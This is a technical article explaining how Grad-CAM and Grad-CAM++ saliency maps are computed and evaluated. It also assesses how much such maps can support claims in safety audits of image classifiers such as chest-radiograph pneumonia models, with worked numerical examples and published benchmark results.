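# Grad-CAM++ and gradient-based saliency maps as evidence in safety audits

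## Saliency maps, convolutional networks and safety audits

A saliency map is a heatmap over an input image that scores each region's importance for a model's output, usually with warm colours for high scores. Gradient-based saliency maps derive these scores from a neural network's gradients. Ordinary training software already computes gradients, so anyone who has the model's weights can make a map with little computation. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ are among the best-known methods. In a safety audit, a supplier may present a set of example maps as evidence. The supplier of a pneumonia classifier, for instance, might show the auditor forty chest radiographs with the lungs highlighted to support the claim that the classifier responds to disease. Whether the maps support that conclusion depends on how the network and the maps work, and to a large extent on exactly what the supplier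 is claiming.

### From image to class score

These classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which take an image as input and output the probability that it belongs to each class. The input is a grid of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey radiograph and three per pixel for a colour photograph. The first layer passes small filters over this grid. Each filter is a block of weights, often three pixels by three. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch of the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge.

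A feature map, or channel, is the grid of activations that one filter produces for an image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, describe it as a map of where a visual pattern is present. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps, so that edges combine into corners and textures and, many layers later, into something like a rib or the border of the heart. The network learns these patterns in training, which adjusts the weights over many labelled images to reduce errors. It can keep any pattern that helps predict the labels, even one a doctor would reject.

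Feature maps usually get smaller from layer to layer. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used radiographs of 224 by 224 pixels, and their network's last convolutional layer produced 7 by 7 grids. Each cell corresponds to a block of the image 32 pixels wide. A heatmap drawn from that layer therefore has only 49 values, even if it looks smooth.

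The network then turns this stack of grids into a single number per class. Some networks use global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean, and a final linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the means for each class. Others pass the feature maps through fully connected layers, in which every value feeds every unit and the spatial layout is lost. The resulting numbers are called class scores, or logits, and a last step, usually a function called softmax, turns them into probabilities. Gradient methods commonly start from the score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the score rather than the probability to generate images typical of a class, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

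### What a gradient measures

The gradient of a class score gives, for each input number, the rate at which the score would change if that number alone rose by a tiny amount. If the pneumonia score for a radiograph is 4.0 and the gradient at one pixel is 0.5, raising that pixel's value by 0.01 would raise the score to about 4.005. If the gradient were negative, the score would fall. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all these rates in one pass by working backwards from the score through the layers. A pass that runs all the way to the image yields a gradient for every pixel. Grad-CAM starts from the gradients at the last convolutional layer, one for every position in every feature map, so the pass can stop there.

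Simonyan and colleagues justify treating a rate of change as importance by starting with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of how much the pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear overall, but very close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradients.

A gradient describes how the network's score responds to very small changes in the image, but an auditor usually wants to know the effect of a large change, such as removing a hospital's tag from the corner of the film. If the tag has already pushed the score onto a plateau, where a slightly fainter tag would make no difference, the gradient at the tag is close to zero even though erasing the tag would reverse the prediction.

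### What a saliency map describes

The first such attempts aimed to show what networks had learnt. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced activity in the intermediate layers back to the image patterns that triggered it. In the same year, Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels and called the result a class saliency map. Zhou and colleagues used feature maps instead of pixels in class activation mapping (CAM), which sums the last layer's feature maps using the weights of the final linear layer. CAM needs global average pooling just before the output, so engineers had to rebuild and retrain networks of any other design. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed that restriction by weighting each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it.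 Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, argued that Grad-CAM did poorly when an image contained several objects of one class and often covered only part of an object. Their variant weights each position's gradient separately and keeps only positive gradients.

Each of these maps depends on the image, the class and the model's weights. On the same radiograph, the maps for "pneumonia" and "enlarged heart" may highlight different regions. Once a supplier retrains the network, earlier maps no longer describe the model in service. To interpret the maps, an auditor needs the model version, the class and the rule for choosing the images.

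In their review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate methods that approximate a model's overall logic from methods that try to explain a specific prediction. Saliency maps are in the second group, but people usually draw broader conclusions from them. According to *ExSum* (2022), a paper on drawing general conclusions from explanations of single predictions, someone who concludes from a few maps that a model relies on a hospital watermark means that it will probably do so on any image with a watermark. That inference may well be right, but it goes beyond the maps and needs its own support, starting with how the supplier chose the images.

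### Faithfulness and plausibility

A map's faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model computed, and its plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects the model to look at. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Their paper is about language-processing systems, but the warning applies equally to images. They describe a judge who receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that convinces the judge but misrepresents the model may be the worst outcome.

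*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) opens with the example of an engineer who takes over a network for detecting knee arthritis, unaware that it relies on a hospital tag in the radiograph. The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. Networks do learn to detect such marks. Zech and colleagues trained one to recognise which hospital system a chest radiograph came from, and it learnt to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another, a token like that also predicts pneumonia.

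Suppose that a pneumonia classifier does rely on such a tag, and that the supplier's map for one patient highlights the lower left lung. A radiologist would find the map convincing. But the tag may have driven the score while the method highlighted the lung anyway, in which case the map is unfaithful. Or this image may have had no tag, so the network used lung tissue instead. The map would then be faithful, but to a prediction that the defect could not affect. The radiologist cannot tell from the map which of these happened, or whether the model is sound. A map that highlighted the tag would look absurd, but it would be the most useful image in the folder because it would show the defect.

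Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to scores that look objective. *EvalAttAI* (2023), a study of how to evaluate saliency maps, describes measures that count how many important pixels fall inside a region that a person has drawn around the object. A ninety per cent overlap with a radiologist's outline therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Chattopadhyay and colleagues concede that human ratings and how well a map located the object, which researchers in their field had mostly relied on, need not correspond to what drove the network's decision.

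Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a fully faithful explanation would arguably be the entire description of the model, which nobody could read. Jacovi and Goldberg argue instead for a graded standard, under which a method can be faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. This seems the workable standard for an audit, provided that somebody states in advance how much faithfulness is enough and how they will measure it.

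### Audits and assurance cases

The European Union Agency for Railways defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it against set criteria. Auditors are independent if they are not responsible for what they examine. According to ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the criteria may come from law, a standard or an organisation's own policies. The guidelines concern how organisations are managed more than individual pieces of software, but their terms also apply to software. An audit is first-party when a developer checks its own classifier, second-party when a hospital checks its supplier, and third-party when a certification body or regulator does the checking.

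Learned software is harder to audit. Engineers traditionally wrote the rules for a program's behaviour, and a reviewer could compare the code with the specification. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) point out in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that a learned model gets its rules from training data, so the specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well. A reviewer can't find a line of code that reads "ignore the tag", which is much of the appeal of a picture that seems to show what the model responds to.

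Safety engineers often use evidence to support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case is one type of assurance case; others concern security or other properties. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2021) ties the argument to a defined application in a defined environment. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes assurance cases as the emerging consensus for systems that contain learned components, and *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) supplies argument patterns for such components.

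An assurance case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the classifier is acceptably safe as a second reader of chest radiographs at these four hospitals". A claim that broad rests on narrower ones, such as "the classifier's pneumonia predictions do not depend on tags or other markings". The evidence beneath these claims might be a test report or the folder of forty maps. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and with saliency maps it is the part most likely to be missing. It would need to include the reason why highlighted lungs in forty images are relevant to markings in all the others, along with its assumptions, such as that the mapping method is faithful for this network.

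A reviewer can attack any of these parts. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses the term "defeater" for a doubt or objection that challenges a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. An obvious defeater for the folder is that the maps would look the same if the classifier did depend on tags. This objection is serious because *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a stricter method for building assurance cases, requires evidence both to be consistent with a claim and to distinguish it from its alternatives.

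### What suppliers claim with saliency maps

Selvaraju and colleagues presented Grad-CAM as a way to show which regions mattered for a prediction, expose bias in a training set, and help users place appropriate trust in a model. Audits make three similar claims: that the model used a certain region, that it does not rely on a shortcut, and that a user can trust a particular prediction. Each claim needs different evidence because each has different alternatives to rule out.

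The claim that the model used a certain region concerns one prediction. The alternative is that the score came from somewhere else and the map would have looked much the same anyway. More maps from the same method would not distinguish the two, because the method itself is in doubt. Auditors have to intervene, for example by covering or altering the region to see whether the score changes. They can also run a randomization test, which checks that the map changes when the model's weights or training labels are randomized. This test can expose a method that draws similar maps for any network, but passing it does not prove that the highlighted region produced the score.

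A claim that the model does not rely on a shortcut is much broader, because it covers every image the model will meet in service. Maps of untagged images provide little evidence for it, since a model that depends on the tag and one that does not may behave alike on those images. The developer first has to list the suspected shortcuts. For each one, the tester needs images that contain the feature, and the model's scores for the same images with the feature added or removed. Adebayo and colleagues note that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise, so a radiologist should help the developer draw up the list. Shortcuts that nobody has thought of remain a problem. Testing accuracy on data from hospitals that contributed nothing to training may reveal that such a shortcut exists, but it may not identify the shortcut, and it will miss any that also works at the new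 hospitals.

The question of whether to trust a particular prediction arises mostly in daily use, when a clinician has a radiograph, the predicted label and a map, and must decide whether to act. Even an entirely faithful map does not settle the question, because a network can respond to the right patch of lung and still misclassify a tumour as an infection. To support a claim that maps help identify trustworthy predictions, the supplier would need to show, over many cases with known diagnoses, that some stated property of the map is associated with correct predictions and adds information beyond the probability the classifier already reports. If the supplier claims instead that clinicians decide better with the maps, it needs to compare clinicians' decisions with and without them, on cases that include the model's mistakes.

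## Computing a Grad-CAM map

Grad-CAM generalizes CAM, which is simple enough that working it out by hand shows exactly how the map relates to the class score.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Take a network of the kind CAM requires, with global average pooling and one linear layer at the end. Its last convolutional layer outputs feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each with $Z$ positions. With $w_k^c$ for the linear layer's weights and $b^c$ for an added constant, called the bias, the score of class $c$ is:

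$$S^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i A_i^k\right)$$

The order of the two sums makes no difference. The network averages over positions first and then combines the channels, but combining the channels at each position and averaging afterwards gives the same score. Zhou and colleagues used this to define the class activation map, which holds the combined value for each position:

$$M_i^c = \sum_k w_k^c A_i^k$$

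The mean of this map is the class score minus the bias. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy.

Grad-CAM takes its weights from gradients instead. Selvaraju and colleagues compute the map as follows:

1. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and a class.
2. Run the image through the network and keep the layer's feature maps.
3. Backpropagate the class score to that layer to get the gradients.
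4. Average the gradients within each feature map to get one weight per channel.
5. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results, position by position. This is the raw map.
6. Replace negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU.
7. Normalize the values to a range from 0 to 1.
8. Enlarge the map to the size of the image, colour it and lay it over the image.

Steps 4 to 6 in symbols, with $y^c$ for the class score, are:

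$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_i^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, raising a single activation in channel $k$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ raises the channel's mean by $\epsilon/Z$ and the score by $w_k^c\epsilon/Z$. Every gradient in the channel is therefore $w_k^c/Z$, and so is their average. The raw Grad-CAM map is thus the CAM map divided by $Z$, and normalization removes this factor.

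Many common classifiers have this ending, including the ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet families (Draelos and Carin, 2020, *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*). The equality holds only at the layer that feeds the pooling. In a ResNet, this is the output of the last block, after the network adds the block's input back in, not the output of the last convolution inside the block.

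### An example with three positions

In a small example network, the last convolutional layer outputs two feature maps with three positions each, $A^1 = (3, 2, 0)$ and $A^2 = (0, 4, 0)$. The class score is a weighted sum of the maps' means, with weights +1 and −1 and no bias. The means are 5/3 and 4/3, so the score is 1/3. The gradient of the score is +1/3 at every position in the first map and −1/3 at every position in the second.

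| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First channel × 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 5/3 |
| Second channel × −1/3 | 0 | −4/3 | 0 | −4/3 |
| Raw map | 1 | −2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| After ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The raw map sums to the class score. The first position adds 1 and the second subtracts 2/3, so the score is 1/3. The ReLU sets the second position to zero, and the map then sums to 1, which is three times the score.

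### Why the map is not independent evidence

For a network with this ending, the raw map uses the same activations and weights as the class score, so adding its values over all positions gives exactly that score, apart from the bias. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, compared CAM with rescaled Grad-CAM on eight radiographs and found that they differed by at most 0.0000153, where the peak value was 31.25.

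The map therefore cannot corroborate the decision. If the score exceeds the bias, the raw map must be positive somewhere, whether the prediction is right or wrong. A second radiologist could look at the film and disagree with the classifier, but the map only breaks down the classifier's score and repeats any errors that went into it. An auditor who treats a high pneumonia score and a bright patch as two pieces of evidence for pneumonia is counting the same evidence twice.

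The map shows which cells of the final grid the score came from, which is useful for the claim that the model used a certain region. An auditor cannot tell this from the score alone, because the raw maps (1, −2/3, 0), (0, −2/3, 1) and (1/3, 0, 0) all give a score of 1/3.

The identity fails for a network with several fully connected layers, and generally for any earlier layer. In these cases the gradients can differ between positions. Averaging discards those differences, so the raw map need not sum to the score. Draelos and Carin show that Grad-CAM can then highlight places the model did not use. Such a map is less exact than one for which the identity holds, but it is no more independent of the decision, since it still comes from the model's own activations and gradients.

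### Layer and target class

Two engineers can follow the eight steps on the same model and radiograph and produce different Grad-CAM maps. An auditor therefore needs a record of the choices behind each map, starting with which layer was used.

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because its features come closest to representing object parts while still keeping their positions in the image. In VGG-16, an older classifier that they used for many of their tests, maps from earlier layers located objects progressively worse. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers, but more where the output dimensions changed. A supplier could try a dozen layers and submit whichever map looked most plausible.

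The label "Grad-CAM" also does not specify which layer the map came from. *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification* (2025) averaged the maps of two groups of layers in a ResNet-50. At most one of those groups can feed the pooling, so the identity with the score does not carry over to the average. Other methods combine more layers, but according to *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), none of the earlier ones gives a criterion for choosing which layers to combine. The record should give the layer's exact name in the code, and the supplier should have fixed the choice before seeing any maps.

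The auditor should also check that the layer belongs to the deployed network, because a map from a modified copy describes that copy instead. To get sharper maps, Zhou and colleagues removed several layers from GoogLeNet, which enlarged the final grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, and then added new layers and retrained it. These kinds of changes reduced classification performance by one or two per cent in most of their networks.

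The target class matters just as much, because Grad-CAM can draw a map for any class. It is usually either the class the model predicted or the true label. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) shows a ResNet-18 that mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead. The map for "hammerhead" highlighted only the tail, which offers a clue to the mistake. A map for "tiger shark" would have explained the score of a class the model did not choose, so a supplier that draws all its maps for the true label provides no explanation of the model's errors.

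A Grad-CAM map can correctly locate an object even when the model gives that object's class almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities of the two animals fell below one in a quadrillion, but Grad-CAM still located both. The researchers present this as robustness to manipulated images. It also gives auditors a reason to ask for the mapped class's score and probability alongside every map.

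### Score before or after softmax

Selvaraju and colleagues backpropagate the class score from before the softmax. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found implementations that start from the probability instead. Cai worked out how the two maps are related. If $E^k$ is the raw map for the score of class $k$, and $p^k$ is that class's probability, the raw map for the probability of class $c$ is:

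$$E^c_{\text{prob}} = p^c \sum_{k \neq c} p^k \left(E^c - E^k\right)$$

The probability map thus subtracts the evidence for rival classes, which can help. In one of Cai's examples, the score map for "tiger cat" also highlighted a boxer dog in the same picture, and the probability map did not. But the probability map fades as the predicted probability approaches 1. With two classes, the difference is multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.001 at 0.999. When a network gave a probability of almost 1 to "axolotl", a kind of salamander, the score map highlighted the animal and the probability map did not.

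*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) points out a less visible problem with score maps. Adding the same constant to every class's weight for one channel raises all the scores equally. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the probabilities stay the same, but the map changes.

Suppose the class in the three-position example is "pneumonia", and add a class "healthy" whose two weights are both 0. Adding 1 to the second channel's weight for both classes raises the scores from 1/3 and 0 to 5/3 and 4/3, so the difference is still 1/3 and every prediction is unchanged. However, the raw map for pneumonia changes from (1, −2/3, 0) to (1, 2/3, 0), so the second position, which counted against pneumonia, now appears to support it. The probability map stays the same because the change cancels when one class's map is subtracted from the other's.

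The raw map is therefore a rearrangement of the score, not the probability. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) made this objection to pixel gradients, and Lerma and Lucas add that two training runs could produce models with the same outputs and very different score maps. The problem does not arise for classifiers that compute each finding's probability from that finding's score alone, as many chest radiograph models do. For these classifiers, switching from score to probability multiplies the whole map by one positive number.

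Researchers have not settled on whether to compute the map from scores or probabilities. In the tests of *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), CAM methods did better when applied to probabilities. Lerma and Lucas prefer probabilities in general, but suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with scores because of the fading. Computing both maps takes only one more backward pass, so an auditor of a softmax classifier can reasonably ask for both and investigate any region that appears in only one.

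### Dropping negative values

The ReLU leaves only regions that raised the score. Selvaraju and colleagues justify it partly by how well the maps locate objects. Without it, the localization error rate rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. That supports using it to find objects, but an audit also needs to know what counted against the class. In the three-position example, the final map would not show that the second position cancelled two thirds of the first position's contribution. Similarly, the map for a radiograph might highlight a patch in the lung but omit a hospital tag that lowers the pneumonia score. The tag would still be a shortcut, and it could cause the model to miss pneumonia at that hospital.

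Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients before the ReLU, so that the map highlights the regions that lowered the score. A supplier can produce this second map with almost no extra work, or provide the signed map from before the ReLU instead.

The result also depends on where the ReLU is applied. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, found programs called Grad-CAM that drop negative gradients before averaging, much as Grad-CAM++ does. In the three-position example, dropping them removes the second channel and gives (1, 2/3, 0), which highlights the second position even though its net effect was to lower the score. Cai argues for applying the ReLU after the sum, where it removes exactly the positions with a negative total. The record should state which version the code uses.

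### Normalization

Most programs normalize each map separately, often by dividing it by its largest value. The raw maps (0.01, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0) then both become (1, 0, 0), and a region that barely affected the score looks as important as one that dominated it. Nearly every map normalized this way will show a bright spot, however weak the evidence was.

The magnitudes lost in normalization are informative. When Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether Grad-CAM could reject classes that were absent from an image, they rejected a class if its map's largest value was below a threshold. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends normalizing a whole set of maps by a single value, such as the largest in the set, to keep the colours comparable between images. Audits should do this by default and print each map's own maximum beside it.

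Even with a shared scale, a high peak can make other regions of the same map look faint. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that a single extreme value can distort the normalized map. If the peak over the lung is 20 and a tag contributes 2, the tag appears at a tenth of full brightness, even though it may have pushed the score over the decision threshold.

Another common rule, min-max normalization, subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range. Without a ReLU, it turns the raw map (1, −2/3, 0) into (1, 0, 0.4), so the third position appears at 40 per cent even though it contributed nothing. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) found the same effect in real images. When the minimum was unusually low, almost the entire image looked highlighted.

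When programs rescale a map, they may add a small constant to the range of its values to avoid dividing by zero. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) found that Grad-CAM's raw values can be so close to zero that this constant outweighs them, which leaves even the brightest point below half brightness. A dark map may then reflect the size of the constant, and another program could draw the same values in full colour.

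### Upsampling and colour scale

Programs usually enlarge the map by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, and the resulting smooth outlines can look as if the model had traced an organ. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM missed some bicycles in one picture, and suggest that the bicycle frames were too thin for a 14 by 14 grid. A small hospital tag can likewise share a cell with part of the shoulder. The activation in a cell also depends on a wider area of the image than the block beneath it, so the cell's borders do not mark the limits of what the model used. Displaying the map as square cells shows its real resolution.

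The overlay must also match the image the network received. Cai's experiments, like many others, resized each image and cropped it to a central square. If a classifier crops radiographs this way, a tag near the edge may never reach the network. A supplier who stretches the map over the uncropped film shifts every highlight and may give the impression that the network received the tag but gave it no weight.

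Grad-CAM maps need a colour legend because the same colour can mean different things. In the opening figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red marks evidence for the class in some panels and blue does in others. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* changes the colours in one figure to make the overlap between the map and the outlined object more visible. The paper discloses this change, so it is harmless, but an unexplained change of palette or transparency in a supplier's folder could make one region stand out and another disappear. Cut-offs can also change which regions appear. To draw boxes around objects, Zhou and colleagues kept values above 20 per cent of the map's maximum, while Selvaraju and colleagues used 15 per cent, so a tag at 17 per cent would be kept only under the second rule.

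An auditor can avoid most of these display problems by asking for the raw map as a file of numbers, with the signs intact, along with the preprocessed image. Anyone can then redo the ReLU, normalization, enlargement and colouring. Checking the choice of layer, class or score requires access to the model.

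## Computing a Grad-CAM++ map and judging what it adds

Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed Grad-CAM++ because Grad-CAM can highlight only some of the dogs in a photograph, or only part of a snake. They attribute both failures to the way Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients.

### The toy case

To explain these faults, Chattopadhyay and colleagues use an imaginary network that detects whether an object is present. Its last convolutional layer has three feature maps with 80 positions each, and each map responds to a different part or view of the object. Activations and gradients are both 1 where that part or view is present and 0 elsewhere. The first map has 15 active positions, the second 4 and the third 2, so Grad-CAM weights them by 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The part in the third map then appears less than a seventh as bright as the part in the first, only because it covers less of the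 image.

Weighting each position's gradient separately can correct this. If the method divides every gradient by the sum of the gradients in its feature map, each channel gets a weight of 1, and all parts of the object are equally bright. This could matter in an audit because a hospital tag that fills two positions could fade in the same way next to a lung that fills fifteen.

The toy case assumes that gradients are zero where the pattern is absent. In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, every position in a channel has the same gradient, so the channel's Grad-CAM weight does not depend on how much of the image its pattern covers. The problem can arise in networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, where gradients differ between positions.

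### The formula and its derivation

Grad-CAM++ computes the weight of channel $k$ from its positive gradients:

$$\beta_k^c = \sum_i \alpha_i^{kc}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A_i^k}\right)$$

Here $Y^c$ is a smooth function of the class score $S^c$, and $\alpha_i^{kc}$ is the weight of position $i$. The ReLU sets negative gradients to zero, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues want a channel's importance to reflect features that raise the score. The remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM. They derive the position weights as follows:

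1. Assume that $Y^c$ equals the sum of all the feature maps' activations, with each channel multiplied by its weight: $Y^c = \sum_k \beta_k^c \sum_i A_i^k$.
2. Insert the formula for $\beta_k^c$, leaving out the ReLU.
3. Differentiate both sides twice with respect to one activation, treating the position weights as constants.
4. Solve for the position weight.

The result is:

$$\alpha_i^{kc} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A_i^k)^2}}{2\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A_i^k)^2} + \sum_j A_j^k\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A_i^k)^3}}$$

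This fails if $Y^c$ is the class score itself. The layers above the feature maps usually consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, so the second and third derivatives of the score are zero and the formula gives 0/0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore use $Y^c = \exp(S^c)$. If $g$ is the gradient of the class score at position $i$, the first three derivatives of $Y^c$ are $\exp(S^c)$ times $g$, $g^2$ and $g^3$. The exponential cancels, which leaves a closed form that Lerma and Lucas simplify further:

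$$\alpha_i^{kc} = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + g^3\sum_j A_j^k} = \frac{1}{2 + g\sum_j A_j^k}$$

The position weight is zero by convention wherever the gradient is zero. One backward pass produces all the gradients, so a Grad-CAM++ map takes about as long to compute as a Grad-CAM map.

The formula does not quite produce the equal weights described in the toy case. With score gradients of 1 at the active positions, the position weights are 1/17, 1/6 and 1/4, and the channel weights are 15/17, 2/3 and 1/2. The third part is 57 per cent as bright as the first, compared with 13 per cent under Grad-CAM.

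### The original tests

Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran their main tests on VGG-16. They multiplied each image by its map, pixel by pixel, so that dark areas of the map blacked out the image and bright areas preserved it. They then gave the masked image to the network and compared its confidence in the predicted class with its confidence on the full image. Three measures summarize the results:

- Average drop is the mean percentage fall in confidence. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as 50 per cent, and a rise counts as zero.
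- Increase in confidence is the percentage of images for which confidence rose.
- Win rate is the percentage of images for which one method's map caused a smaller fall than the other's.

The images came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and Pascal VOC 2007, a smaller collection in which people have marked the objects.

| | ImageNet, Grad-CAM | ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ | VOC 2007, Grad-CAM | VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ |
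|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop (lower is better) | 46.56% | 36.84% | 28.54% | 19.53% |
| Increase in confidence (higher is better) | 13.42% | 17.05% | 21.43% | 18.96% |
| Win rate (higher is better) | 29.28% | 70.72% | 39.44% | 61.47% |

Grad-CAM++ did better than Grad-CAM on all three measures on ImageNet. On VOC, its average drop was smaller, but confidence rose in fewer images. The same was true on VOC with ResNet-50. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the average drop was nearly the same for both methods, at 28.90 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and 30.36 per cent for Grad-CAM.

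The researchers tested localization on VOC 2012 by measuring how well the highlighted area overlapped with boxes that people had drawn around the objects, with 1 being a perfect match. When they counted every non-zero pixel, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.34 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.33 for Grad-CAM. When they kept only values above a quarter of the maximum, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.38 and Grad-CAM scored 0.28. Above half of the maximum, the scores were 0.28 and 0.16. Grad-CAM++ thus gained mostly by making more of the object bright.

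The trust study involved 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning. They saw 250 ImageNet photographs, each with its class name and two unlabelled maps, one from Grad-CAM++ and one from Grad-CAM. They chose the map they felt best described the object, or answered "same". Each image was worth one point, divided according to the votes. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM received 56.08, and "same" received 84.23.

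Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM++ inspires greater trust in the model, but that is a doubtful advantage in an audit. Their study used images from the five classes the network recognized best, so it could not show whether the maps helped people notice when trust was misplaced. Both this study and the localization test measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### What average drop rewards

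Average drop has a serious weakness as a test of faithfulness. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so confidence does not fall and the map gets a perfect score. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with "Fake-CAM", a map that is 1 everywhere except the top-left corner. On ImageNet with VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15 per cent, compared with 32.88 per cent for Grad-CAM++. It also beat every real method on increase in confidence.

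Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, tested the measures themselves. They trained networks to recognize coloured shapes on busy backgrounds that gave no clue to the class, so they could assume that a correct map would highlight only the shape. Of all the measures they compared, average drop correlated most weakly with how closely the maps matched these shapes. It also came last on a second synthetic dataset, where they scored maps by removing parts of cartoon birds.

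This weakness favours Grad-CAM++, because its maps are larger. Poppi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM++ maps averaged 44 per cent of maximum brightness on ResNet-50, against 22 per cent for Grad-CAM, and that they were also brighter on the other five networks. When the researchers combined average drop with a penalty for size and a measure of consistency, Grad-CAM++ still led clearly on VGG-16, by 75.65 points to 53.52. The two methods were within a point of each other on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and Grad-CAM led by about three points on two networks of the related ResNeXt design.

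Chattopadhyay and colleagues anticipated the objection about size. At each of a range of fractions, they kept the same share of the brightest pixels from both methods' maps and blacked out the rest. Grad-CAM++ preserved at least as much confidence as Grad-CAM at every fraction. This is better evidence than the headline figures, but later tests have not consistently found an advantage. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021), which proposes another variant, and *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of crop-disease classification, both report a larger average drop in confidence for Grad-CAM++ than for Grad-CAM.

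| Source | Network and images | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | VGG-16, ImageNet | 46.56% | 36.84% |
| Poppi and colleagues | VGG-16, ImageNet | 66.42% | 32.88% |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30.36% | 28.90% |
| Poppi and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32.99% | 12.82% |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 28.54% | 19.53% |
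| *Integrated Grad-CAM* | VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 49.47% | 60.63% |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | ResNet-50, VOC 2007 | 20.86% | 16.19% |
| *Integrated Grad-CAM* | ResNet-50, VOC 2007 | 35.80% | 41.77% |
| *AgroVisNet* | Compact network, 200 leaf images | 41.5% | 61.6% |

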